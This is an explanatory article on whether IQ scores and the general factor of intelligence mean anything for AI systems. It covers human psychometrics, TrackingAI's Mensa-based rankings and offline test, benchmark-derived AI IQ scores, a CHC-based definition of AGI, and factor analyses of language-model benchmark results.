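# Do IQ and Other Measures of Human Intelligence Apply to AI Systems and to Superintelligence?

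## What an IQ score and the general factor mean in humans

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that ranks a person among other people by performance on a set of mental tests. Psychologists have used such scores in schools, clinics and hiring for over a century, and have argued about them for about as long. More recently, people have begun to give the same tests to language models, which are AI systems that learn to predict text and usually get further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some writers also place superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains, further up the same scale. AI researchers have their own measure, the benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Whether an IQ score is informative about a machine depends first on what it means for a person.

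Intelligence is a construct, an attribute that nobody can observe directly and that researchers infer from behaviour, here from answers on a test. Constructs are legitimate in science, and *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) lists anxiety, self-esteem and, from physics, energy as other examples. But because intelligence is inferred, a claim about someone's intelligence based on a test score always needs an argument linking the two.

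### From answers to a score

Alfred Binet and Theodore Simon built the first practical intelligence test in 1905. It gave each child a single overall score, which eventually became the IQ, according to *Specific Abilities in the Workplace*. The "quotient" in IQ comes from early versions, which divided a child's mental age by their real age. Modern tests score people by rank instead.

A test publisher writes a large number of items (single questions or puzzles), tries them out, and keeps those that separate stronger from weaker test-takers. The publisher then gives the finished test, under fixed instructions, to a reference sample of people who resemble the population in question, usually sorted by age. From then on, a new test-taker's raw score matters only for where it falls among the scores of that sample. Suppose someone answers 41 items correctly and this beats 84 per cent of the reference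 group of the same age. On a bell curve, that rank lies one standard deviation above the mean. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread.) Writing z for the distance from the mean in standard deviations, the conversion is:

IQ = 100 + 15z

So this person has an IQ of 115. A person exactly in the middle has an IQ of 100. At an IQ of 130, z is 2, and on the bell curve about 2.3 per cent of people, or 1 in 44, score higher. At 145, z is 3, and only 0.135 per cent, or about 1 in 740, score higher. The Psychologist reports that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, admits the top 2 per cent, which on this scale means an IQ of about 131 or above.

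An article in Discover rightly points out that test-makers construct the IQ scale to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The bell shape therefore doesn't prove that the tests have found something natural, though people sometimes take it that way. The score is norm-referenced, meaning that it gives a person's position relative to a group, not an amount of anything. An IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, and the step from 100 to 115 may not cover as much ability as the step from 130 to 145. Scores at the top of the scale are also rare, and a reference sample of 2,000 people would contain about three above 145.

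### The general factor

A typical IQ battery combines scores on tasks as different as defining words, completing abstract patterns, recalling digits and quickly matching symbols. The justification for combining them is the positive manifold, the finding that scores on different cognitive tests all correlate positively across test-takers. The finding goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* criticizes existing tests but nonetheless states that researchers have replicated the finding many times across cultures and populations.

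Gignac and Szodorai report that the average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. At 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean on a vocabulary test will on average score one standard deviation above the mean on a spatial test. Individual scores vary widely around that average, and plenty of people are good with words but poor with shapes.

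Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that could reproduce a whole table of correlations. Applied to intelligence tests, it yields a dimension called the general factor, or *g*, which correlates positively with every test. The size of *g* follows almost directly from the correlations between tests. If every pair of tests correlated at exactly r, a single factor would reproduce the table perfectly, and each test would correlate with it at √r. The factor would then account for a share r of the variance in each test's scores. Average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 therefore imply a general factor that accounts for a little under half of the variance. Real tables are less regular, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent, which leaves roughly half of the variance in any one test to something other than *g*.

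Some of that remainder has a structure too. Vocabulary correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with the mental rotation of shapes. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model represents such clusters on three levels, with narrow skills at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 broad abilities in the current version, six of them still tentative, including the sense of smell. The established ones include working memory capacity, processing speed and visual processing.

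The two broad abilities that matter most for what follows are fluid reasoning and comprehension knowledge. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on learned knowledge. The typical test shows a grid of abstract figures with one missing. Comprehension knowledge is what a person has absorbed from a culture, such as vocabulary and general information. Fluid reasoning begins to decline after young adulthood, while comprehension knowledge keeps growing into late adulthood. Fluid reasoning is statistically almost indistinguishable from *g*, so Kovacs and Conway (2019) recommend it as the best stand-in for overall IQ when there is time for only one measure.

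### A thermometer or an index

Nobody seriously disputes *g* as a summary of correlations. The quarrel is over whether it is also a cause.

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) uses two comparisons to explain two ways to interpret the general factor. If you read a set of mediocre thermometers in many places and run a factor analysis on the readings, the resulting factor is temperature, which is real and causes the readings. The same analysis of economic indicators gives an index that summarises them well enough, but no one thinks the index makes companies prosper. Psychologists call the first kind of variable reflective and the second formative.

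Kovacs and Conway think *g* is an index. A general factor follows mathematically whenever all the correlations between test scores are positive, so using the factor to explain the correlations only restates them. They call this "an illusion of explanation". Even Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of *g*, thought it was a mistake to regard it as a psychological process. Gignac and Szodorai explain that, in Jensen's view, *g* shows up only in the differences between people, so finding it requires a population. By contrast, a psychologist can study memory in one person, as Hermann Ebbinghaus did on himself.

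None of this rules out a common cause. Readings from a set of thermometers also produce a general factor, and they do have a common cause, the temperature. There are at least four serious explanations for the correlations.

### Where the correlations might come from

Spearman attributed the general factor to a single source, which he pictured as a kind of mental energy. His successors have proposed processing speed, working memory, brain size and neural efficiency. There is good evidence that each of these matters, but psychologists have not agreed that any of them is *the* cause, and after a century that is a serious weakness of the single-source view. Gignac and Szodorai find some support for the view in an experiment by Schmiedek and colleagues, in which 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person's working memory was better, their memory for events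 tended to be better too, which may point to a shared foundation within individuals as well as between them. But the sample was small, the tests covered a narrow range, and a bad night's sleep would presumably produce the same pattern.

Godfrey Thomson argued from 1916 that correlations between tests did not require a single source. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* he used dice to show this, so that nobody could dispute the psychology. A small example in the same spirit uses a red, a blue and a green die, with one throw of all three representing one person. Test A scores red plus blue, test B scores blue plus green, and test C scores green plus red. The dice are independent, and no die counts toward all three tests. But any two tests share one of their two dice, so over many throws every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A factor analysis of these scores returns a general factor that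 accounts for half the variance of each test, much like the human one, although no single ability underlies the scores.

The total of the three test scores is still a useful index, even though it doesn't cause the scores. It equals exactly twice the sum of the dice, and it would predict anything else that depended on all three dice.

An example with three tests is easy to construct, because one factor can always reproduce three equal positive correlations. Thomson's mature theory covers any number of tests. It holds that the mind contains a large stock of elementary components, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them. If one test draws on a fraction p₁ of the bonds and another on a fraction p₂, the expected correlation between them is √(p₁p₂). With 60 and 40 per cent, that is 0.49. Spearman's check for a general factor was whether r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃ for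 any four tests, where r₁₃ is the correlation between the first and third tests, and so on. Thomson's formula also satisfies this equation, since both products equal √(p₁p₂p₃p₄). *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) concluded that Thomson's and Spearman's models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about the brain.

There are substantial objections to Thomson's theory. Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, and that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly while forward and backward digit recall correlate only modestly. They also noted that brain damage sometimes causes very specific impairments, whereas overlapping samples should lead to general ones. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues are not sure that the evidence for these objections is robust. Tredoux (2025) argues more fundamentally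 in *A Gaggle of g's* that if every bond can help with every test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided *g* into parts and renamed it. This seems right about Thomson's mature theory, but it doesn't apply to his dice example, in which each die is excluded from one test. The bare possibility he wanted to establish therefore still stands.

The mutualism account changes the question from what tests share to how abilities grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), compare the mind to a lake. Healthy lakes may do better than unhealthy ones on water quality and on the number and diversity of species all at once, yet ecologists do not need to posit a general lake factor, since the parts of an ecosystem affect one another. Likewise, a larger vocabulary helps a child to reason and better reasoning helps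 the child to learn words. For two abilities x₁ and x₂ with growth rate a, the model for the first is:

dx₁/dt = a·x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·c·x₁x₂/K₁

The first term is ordinary growth that levels off at a limit K₁, which depends on genes and environment. The second is the growth that x₂ adds to x₁, with strength c. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + c·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + c·x₁. If the limits K₁ and K₂ vary equally and independently across people, there is no common source of talent, but the final abilities still have a correlation of 2c/(1 + c²). For a modest c of 0.25, this is 0.47.

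Some direct evidence supports the mutualism theory. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in abstract reasoning, and vice versa, and a mutualism model fitted the changes better than a *g* model did. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only two abilities over a short part of life. Gignac has objected that the general factor is already stable from the age of three, when abilities should have had little time to strengthen each other, but Van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise.

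Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's but is more specific about what overlaps. Most tests require a person to keep a goal in mind, hold attention and resist distraction. These executive processes act as a bottleneck, limiting performance on verbal and spatial items alike when they are weak but not when they are strong. There are several such processes, and no single one has to be involved in every test. The theory fits the observation that recalling digits backwards, which demands more mental control, correlates more strongly with *g* than recalling them forwards. It also implies that abilities should correlate less among high scorers, but the evidence for this is weaker than Kovacs and Conway suggest. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis confirmed the tendency, but only a little more than half of the studies in it directly supported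 the hypothesis, and the effect does not seem to be strong.

Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues accept that a common cause, overlap and mutual growth could all contribute to the correlations between test scores. The correlations alone cannot settle which explanations are right. But the three rivals to Spearman's theory do show that a general factor can arise from shared components within the human mind or from the way it develops, without a single underlying quantity of intelligence.

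### What the scores are good for

IQ scores are useful partly because they are fairly stable over time. Breit and colleagues pooled 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 participants and found a correlation of 0.76 between scores at age 20 and scores five years later. In the Scottish Mental Surveys, scores at age 11 correlated at 0.67 with scores 59 years later. Preschool scores are much less stable. Individuals' scores can also change even when the correlation is high. *Intelligence as a Developing Function* points out that a correlation of 0.7 leaves more than half of the variation in later scores unexplained.

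The other practical argument is that *g* predicts life outcomes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity among them. The link with school achievement is appreciable but far from complete. Gignac and Szodorai put the shared variance below 50 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation below about 0.71. IQ can be useful for prediction even if *g* is not a cause. Kovacs and Conway, for example, reject *g* as a cause but still recommend IQ for predicting real-life outcomes.

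In Discover, the psychologist Ken Richardson says that the correlation between IQ and job performance fades over time, and that much of the research behind it is decades old and relies on poor measures of performance. According to the article, the correlation with socioeconomic status may also partly reflect the influence of wealth on test results. Breit and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of twin and adoption studies in which genetic influences account for up to 75 per cent of the stability of scores in adulthood. Critics reply that twin studies assume that identical twins are raised no more alike than fraternal twins, which is often untrue.

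Richardson's deepest objection is that there is little agreed theory of what goes on inside a person who scores well, so we can't say what the score measures. Warne, a psychologist who is chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, answers that scores correlate with brain size and reaction time, and that this would be inexplicable if they measured something other than cognitive ability. They can both be right, because the correlation with brain size, which Tredoux puts at about 0.4 in adults, is strong enough to count as evidence but far too weak to serve as a theory of what the score measures.

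Warne defends the tests, but he argues that validity is a property of a particular use of a score, not of the test itself. A score might be a good reason to hire someone but not to give or refuse them a transplant. The tests also don't measure motivation, creativity or social skill. And a test that works for English-speaking American adults may not work in another culture, so professional standards require evidence that it works in a new group before anyone uses it there.

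## How AI systems are given IQ scores, and what they score

For Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here’s What I Discovered*, a psychologist copied the exact questions of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most commonly used IQ test, into ChatGPT. Others now regularly rank models by IQ. Maxim Lott, who runs the website TrackingAI, gives models a human test, while Ryan Shea's website AI IQ converts their results on AI benchmarks into IQ points. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) graded models on each ability in the CHC model and reported a percentage instead of an IQ.

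### A human test for machines

Lott uses Mensa Norway's free online *IQ Test*, which has 35 puzzles. Each is a grid of nine boxes with one left empty, and the test-taker chooses the missing shape from six options. The time limit is 25 minutes, and each correct answer earns a point, with no penalty for wrong ones. The test gives scores between 85 and 145, which Mensa Norway describes as an indication and no substitute for a professional test. Mensa International, which uses the same author's questions with permission, offers its version "for entertainment purposes only".

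In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), Lott reports that all the models failed when he showed them the puzzles as pictures. But GPT-4's answers sometimes contained sound reasoning about a misread picture, so he put the puzzles into words, trying to be precise enough that a smart blind person could draw each one. In this version, GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers over two attempts, which corresponds to an IQ of 85. Claude 3, which came out while Lott was writing the post, was the first model in his ranking to score above 100.

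Mensa Norway gives no score below 85. Lott noticed that each question is worth three IQ points near the bottom of the scale, so he extended the line downwards. His rule amounts to:

IQ ≈ 85 + 3 × (correct answers − 13)

Random guessing gets 5.8 of the 35 questions right on average, which the formula converts to a score of 63.5. Lott gives the same figure as the baseline for guessing. A score in the low 60s on this test is therefore no evidence of ability. Voronoi's *Ranked The Smartest AI Models in 2026* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 63 in the previous year's results when it worked from pictures.

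The formula also works for higher scores. OpenAI's o1 answered 25 of the 35 questions correctly, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. The formula gives 121 for that result, and the newsletter What's brewing in AI reported 120. In April 2025, CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reported the next big jump. By the same formula, a score of 136 means o3 got about 30 answers right.

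### Scores above the maximum

The highest reported scores then exceeded 145, the maximum on Mensa Norway's test. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* gives 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro, and in the spring of 2026 CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* reported 150 for its successor. TrackingAI averages scores over several attempts, but an average of scores capped at 145 cannot exceed 145.

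Lott's formula may explain the averages of 147 and 150. If he extends the line upwards as he did downwards, a perfect test scores 85 + 3 × 22 = 151 points, and those averages correspond to between 33 and 35 correct answers. Neither article explains its figure, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

CryptoSlate adds that a score of 150 puts the model above 99.96 per cent of people, and mentions Einstein and Feynman. The test can't support that, because it doesn't distinguish between people who score above 145. The difference between 145 and 150 is fewer than two puzzles, yet on the bell curve about 1 person in 740 scores above 145 and only 1 in 2,300 scores above 150.

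The ceiling also undermines forecasts. *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* (Jaš and Gams, 2025) fitted straight lines to the best monthly scores on TrackingAI from May 2024 to September 2025. It projected scores on the Mensa test of 160 by May 2026 and 170 by September 2026. Neither score is possible, because a model that answers every question correctly gets 151. Lott's own forecast in The Deep Dive, that models would start to pass 140 in 2026, was too cautious for the public test, where the top model reached around 140 by September 2025.

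### Words instead of pictures

TrackingAI now gives some models the pictures and others the descriptions. It often tests both versions of the same model, and their scores can be very different. In the table below, the o1 Pro scores come from CryptoSlate and the rest from Money.bg (2026), a Bulgarian website that reproduced a TrackingAI ranking from that spring.

| Model | Puzzles in words | Puzzles as pictures |
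|---|---|---|
| o1 Pro (2025) | 122 | 86 |
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | below 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 130 | below 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

Describing a puzzle in words solves part of it. Someone looking at a grid has to notice that the number of dots matters and the thickness of the lines doesn't, while a description such as "two black dots, upper left" already picks out the features the describer thought worth mentioning. The model still has to find the rule, which is arguably the more interesting part, but people have to do both. Mensa's scale also applies to the picture version, so a score of 130 on the worded version compares a machine that read the puzzles with people who looked at them. CryptoSlate points out that models also get the full prompt instantly and have no limit on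 processing speed.

Most models in the table score higher when the puzzles are described in words than when they are shown as pictures, three of them by more than 30 points. GPT-5.4 Pro is a strange exception, tying for first place with pictures but coming last in the whole ranking with descriptions. Its score of 73 there corresponds to nine correct answers out of 35, about three more than guessing would produce. It is hard to believe that a model could solve nearly every puzzle from a picture but so few from a careful description.

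Averaging good scores can't produce the 73, but averaging could hide a technical failure. TrackingAI averaged the seven most recent attempts in 2025 and still used a rolling average in 2026. If a model got 32 answers right on two attempts and produced nothing usable on the other five, its average would be about nine correct answers. Refusals, timeouts or answers in a format that the marking software can't read could all have this effect. CryptoSlate reports that TrackingAI repeats a prompt up to ten times when a model refuses, but it describes prompts about how far a model agrees with a statement, so the procedure seems to belong to an opinion questionnaire and not to the puzzles.

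Another score also looks like the result of a fault. Money.bg reports that the leader on TrackingAI's private test, which it calls GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 130 on that test and only 73 on the public one. (This may be GPT-5.4 Pro under the wrong name, since that model has the same public score.) A model that had memorised the public questions would show the opposite pattern. The most likely explanation is a fault in how TrackingAI gave or marked the worded test, but Money.bg states no cause. Whatever the cause, the 73 is very weak evidence of how well the model reasons.

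### The test that stays offline

Mensa Norway's puzzles have been on the web for years, and Lott's 2024 post includes detailed examples of his descriptions. Models may therefore have seen the questions or close copies in their training data, a problem called contamination. To check whether o1 had memorised the answers, Lott wrote a private test of new questions and kept them off the internet. All the models did worse on these, but o1 kept a large lead.

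In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the offline one. On the bell curve, 136 is higher than 99 per cent of people score and 116 is higher than 86 per cent. GPT-4o scored 95 on the public test and 64 on the offline one, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 106 and 97.

The offline test may be harder, as CryptoSlate says it is, in which case the gap overstates the contamination. CryptoSlate also complains that TrackingAI doesn't explain how it converts raw scores into IQ points. Giving both tests to the same group of people would show whether the offline test is harder. If they averaged 100 on each, the 20 points that o3 lost would have to come from something about o3.

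The gaps vary between models, which a difference in difficulty wouldn't easily explain. For example, o1 Pro dropped from 122 to 107 when given the puzzles in words but rose from 86 to 97 when given them as pictures. Training data that included text about the public puzzles would explain this pattern, but this is only one model and CryptoSlate gives no margins of error.

Jaš and Gams favour contamination as the explanation. They observe that older models hold up fairly well against newer ones on the public test, while nearly all the best offline scores belong to recent models. Their other argument, that public scores grew faster, is weaker, because by their own approximate figures the best public score rose 60 points (from 80 to 140) and the best offline score rose 55 (from 70 to 125).

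The rise in offline scores is therefore the more important finding, since memorised answers can't account for much of it. Memorisation can't be ruled out entirely, because models may have met similar puzzles elsewhere or learned the format, as TrackingAI's researchers acknowledge. The offline leader scored 130 in spring 2026, somewhat below the 140 that Jaš and Gams had projected for June.

News reports often omit which test a score comes from. IBTimes UK's *Grok-4 Hits 126 IQ and Challenges Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put Grok-4 in second place on "the latest TrackingAI benchmark". The 126 presumably came from the offline test, since the best score on the public test had already reached about 140 two months earlier. A reader who compared it with o3's 136 on the public test would wrongly conclude that AI performance had declined.

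### From benchmarks to IQ points

According to VentureBeat (2026), AI IQ, created by the engineer and entrepreneur Shea, uses results from twelve existing benchmarks instead of giving models an IQ test. It sorts these results into four areas. The abstract area uses two sets of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The mathematical area includes FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, and the programming area includes SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software. The academic area uses tests of expert knowledge such as Humanity's Last Exam.

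The site then turns each benchmark result into an implied IQ by means of a curve that Shea set by hand. If a benchmark is easy, or if its questions have probably leaked into training data, he compresses the top of its curve so that a perfect result earns fewer points. Every model then gets a score in each area, and its IQ is the plain average of the four:

IQ = ¼ (IQ abstract + IQ maths + IQ programming + IQ academic)

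In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, about 136. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 132, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 131 each. Several Chinese models scored between 112 and 118. The site's estimate for GPT-4 Turbo in October 2023 was about 75, so the frontier rose by roughly 60 points in 30 months.

All these figures depend on the curves. VentureBeat says that the site shows their shapes but doesn't publish the exact transformations, so this example uses invented curves and only two areas. Suppose that both curves are straight lines, rising from an IQ of 70 at 0 per cent to 150 at 100 per cent. Model A solves 90 per cent of the abstract puzzles and 30 per cent of the maths problems, which gives it IQs of 142 and 94, an average of 118. Model B solves 60 and 55 per cent, which gives it 118 and 114, an average of 116. Now suppose that Shea decides the abstract puzzles are too easy and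 lowers the top of that curve from 150 to 130. Model A's average falls to 109 and model B's to 110, so model B now ranks higher, although neither model's answers have changed.

The makers of a human test can't choose so freely which raw score corresponds to which IQ, because the reference sample fixes this. A reference sample probably couldn't do the same for FrontierMath, since nearly all adults would score zero and the test couldn't rank them. So an AI IQ of 136 means that Shea thinks the model's benchmark results deserve that score, not that the model beats 99 per cent of people at anything in particular.

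The site also has to judge how to treat missing results. A model needs scores in at least two of the four areas, and the site fills the gaps in a way that deliberately lowers the total, so a developer can't gain by withholding a bad result. But this also means that a model's IQ can rise when somebody runs a missing benchmark, even though the model hasn't changed.

The site's emotional intelligence score has a similar correction. One of its two components uses Claude as a judge, so AI IQ subtracts 200 points from that component for every model from Anthropic, Claude's developer. VentureBeat fairly calls this self-correction unusual, though the size of the deduction is a judgment call.

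Shea's site and Lott's give similar scores to some models but not to others. Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 129 on AI IQ and 130 on the worded Mensa test, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 131 and 141. Other indices produce numbers that look like IQ scores but aren't. The research organisation Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an index on which GPT-5 scores 150, but it chose the scale for convenience and calls it arbitrary.

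### Grading against the CHC model

One critic quoted by VentureBeat complains that GPT-5.5 has reached the top of a well-known knowledge test but still fails half the time on ClockBench, another benchmark. An average score hides when a system is far above humans on some tasks and far below them on others. Hendrycks and colleagues report the profile of scores as well as the total.

"A Definition of AGI" defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the CHC model and makes each worth 10 per cent of an AGI score. Each ability is divided into narrower ones. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 per cent each. The definition specifies kinds of task, with examples, rather than a fixed set of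 questions. Testers judge by hand whether a model can do these tasks, using the best evaluations available at the time.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
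| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero for memory storage. They knew a great deal but could not continually learn new things and retain them, as any healthy adult can. The score for on-the-spot reasoning, which corresponds to fluid reasoning, rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 between the two models. These scores date from October 2025, and OpenAI has released several models since.

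GPT-5's total of 57 per cent is the share of a checklist that it completed, not an IQ of 57 or a rank among people. Parts of the checklist are demanding. The sample questions include the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of the Guardian Council in Iran, and many well-educated adults would miss both. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they want abilities that educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, but 100 per cent on the knowledge section looks closer to that combined knowledge.

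The CHC model also leaves more decisions open than the table suggests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with borrowing a structure that its proponents can't revise at will, but objects that they still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines and how to weight and combine the abilities.

These choices can change the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out an older version of the CHC model with 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch. They also count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two abilities, while the older version counts them as one. If they had counted one and weighted the remaining nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61 per cent instead of 57. The rule for combining abilities matters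 far more. Someone who thought that a mind without lasting memory could not be general might multiply the ten scores instead of adding them, which would give GPT-5 a total of zero.

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, also tested language models against the CHC model, and concluded that such testing is a category error. He covered fluid reasoning, crystallized knowledge (another name for comprehension knowledge), quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. He marked every answer twice, first by exact matching, which accepted only answers identical to the expected one, and then by having a language model judge whether the answer contained the right idea.

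On quantitative questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98 per cent with the judge and 30 per cent with exact matching. The average gap between the two marks was much wider for long explanatory answers than for short ones. This is evidence that a marking rule can make a capable model look incompetent, and it makes a marking fault a more plausible explanation for GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 73.

Reddy's IQ scores are much less useful. They run from 85.0 for Claude 3 Opus to 121.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the judge gave Claude 3 Opus the higher mark in all four abilities. When Reddy used a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score dropped to 80.7. Four of the eight models have an IQ of exactly 85, 100 or 115 under both calculations, which looks more like default values than measurement. Reddy converts raw scores with the usual formula but doesn't state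 the human average and spread he used, so nobody can check the conversion.

The "paradox" of the title concerns crystallized knowledge, and the paper contradicts itself about it. The abstract reports exact-match accuracy on these questions first as close to zero and then as 100 per cent for every model. The results table also gives 100 per cent. But in the paper's example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with a full sentence about Paris and gets zero for exact matching. If the marking worked as Reddy describes, wordy models could hardly have matched all 50 expected answers exactly while the judge rejected many of the same answers. An error in the marking software is a simpler explanation than the alien nature of machine minds.

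Reddy also presents several "theorems" without proving them. In one, he claims that any general factor in language models is a function of training data, architecture, prompts and the way software splits text into pieces, and that it has nothing in common with human *g*. He doesn't specify the function or derive the conclusion. In his "impossibility theorem", he puts the chance of eight models all getting 50 out of 50 at about 1 in 10¹²⁰. That calculation treats every answer as a guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right. If each model had a 99 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, the probability of eight perfect scores would be about 2 per cent.

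## Whether AI systems have a general factor of intelligence

Some AI scores, including those on the site AI IQ, average a model's results on very different tasks. The usual justification for averaging people's scores this way is the positive manifold, which means that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. Several researchers have found the same pattern in language models, often stronger than in people. They disagree about its cause, and some of the possible causes have little to do with intelligence.

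### Models as test-takers

The method comes from psychology, with language models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The researcher makes a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, and then looks for a general factor.

Two common ways to do this are factor analysis and principal component analysis. Factor analysis sets aside part of the variance in each test as error or as specific to that test. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of all the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, without setting any aside. This sum is the first component.

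Suppose that K tests all correlate with one another at r, and that the researcher has put every test on a scale where its variance is 1, so the total variance is K. The best weighted sum then gives every test the same weight, 1/√K. The variance of this sum is 1 + (K − 1)r, so its share of the total is:

share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If 12 tests have an average correlation of 0.73, the first principal component explains about 75 per cent of the variance in scores. If the average is 0.47, which is typical of human tests, it explains about 51 per cent. A high percentage follows from high correlations, so it is not a separate finding.

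The same formula can be written as r + (1 − r)/K. The first term, r, is the share of variance that a single common factor would explain. The second term arises because the first component also includes some of the variance specific to individual tests. This term is small with 12 tests but not with four or five. Four uncorrelated tests would still give a first component with 25 per cent of the variance. Percentages from studies with different methods or different numbers of benchmarks are therefore only roughly comparable.

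### What the studies found

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the first attempt to Burnell and colleagues in 2023. They analysed the scores of 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and comprehension correlated with both other factors, so a general factor above the three was possible. But the statistical fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.90 is the usual minimum. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to their small sample, which had fewer models than tasks.

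Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used far more models. For the final version, published in 2024, they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so they removed clusters of redundant models, and models of the same size with very similar names, which left 591. Two larger samples, filtered less strictly for near-copies, gave much the same results.

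They sorted 12 tests into four abilities from the CHC model: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. One fluid reasoning test was HellaSwag, in which a model reads the start of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to bath a reluctant dog, and picks the most plausible continuation. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

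However, the structure that Ilić and Gignac had predicted, with four separate abilities and a general factor above them, failed because the calculation returned negative variances for two of the abilities, which is impossible. Part of the problem was that the labels were guesses about what each benchmark measures, and the guess that HellaSwag measures fluid reasoning was evidently a poor one. HellaSwag correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning, which both consisted of maths problems.

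Ilić and Gignac then tried models with one factor and with two, and neither fitted well enough. The model they accepted has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor behind the knowledge and reading tests. It also allows three pairs of tests to correlate for reasons other than these factors, and they added one of these pairs after the software indicated that it would improve the fit. Because they adjusted the model to the data instead of predicting its structure, confirming it would require a new sample. The adjustments matter less for the general factor, since correlations this high would produce one under almost any method.

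In the accepted version, the general factor accounts for 65.6 per cent of the variance. This is the square of the average loading, 0.81, where a test's loading is its correlation with the factor. The first component of the same scores would account for about 75 per cent, because it also includes variance that the accepted version assigns elsewhere.

According to Ilić and Gignac, the factor is stronger in models than in people partly because random error weakens correlations, and models' scores contain very little of it. Reliability, the share of variance that isn't random error, had a median of 0.97 across the 12 tests. The official average for subtests of the Wechsler scale is 0.88, though Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is more realistic. Many of the 12 tests had hundreds of questions, and models don't get tired. Another reason is that the 12 tests covered a narrow range, and tests of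 similar abilities tend to correlate more strongly. Verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales, for example, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, more than human tests in general.

They find that neither reason fully explains the gap, but together they nearly do. Correcting a correlation for random error means dividing it by the reliability of the tests, assuming both are equally reliable. At a reliability of 0.80, the human correlations of 0.55 to 0.60 rise to 0.69 to 0.75. The models' correlation of 0.73 rises only to about 0.75. So the general factor in models may be no stronger than the one people would show on equally long and narrow tests.

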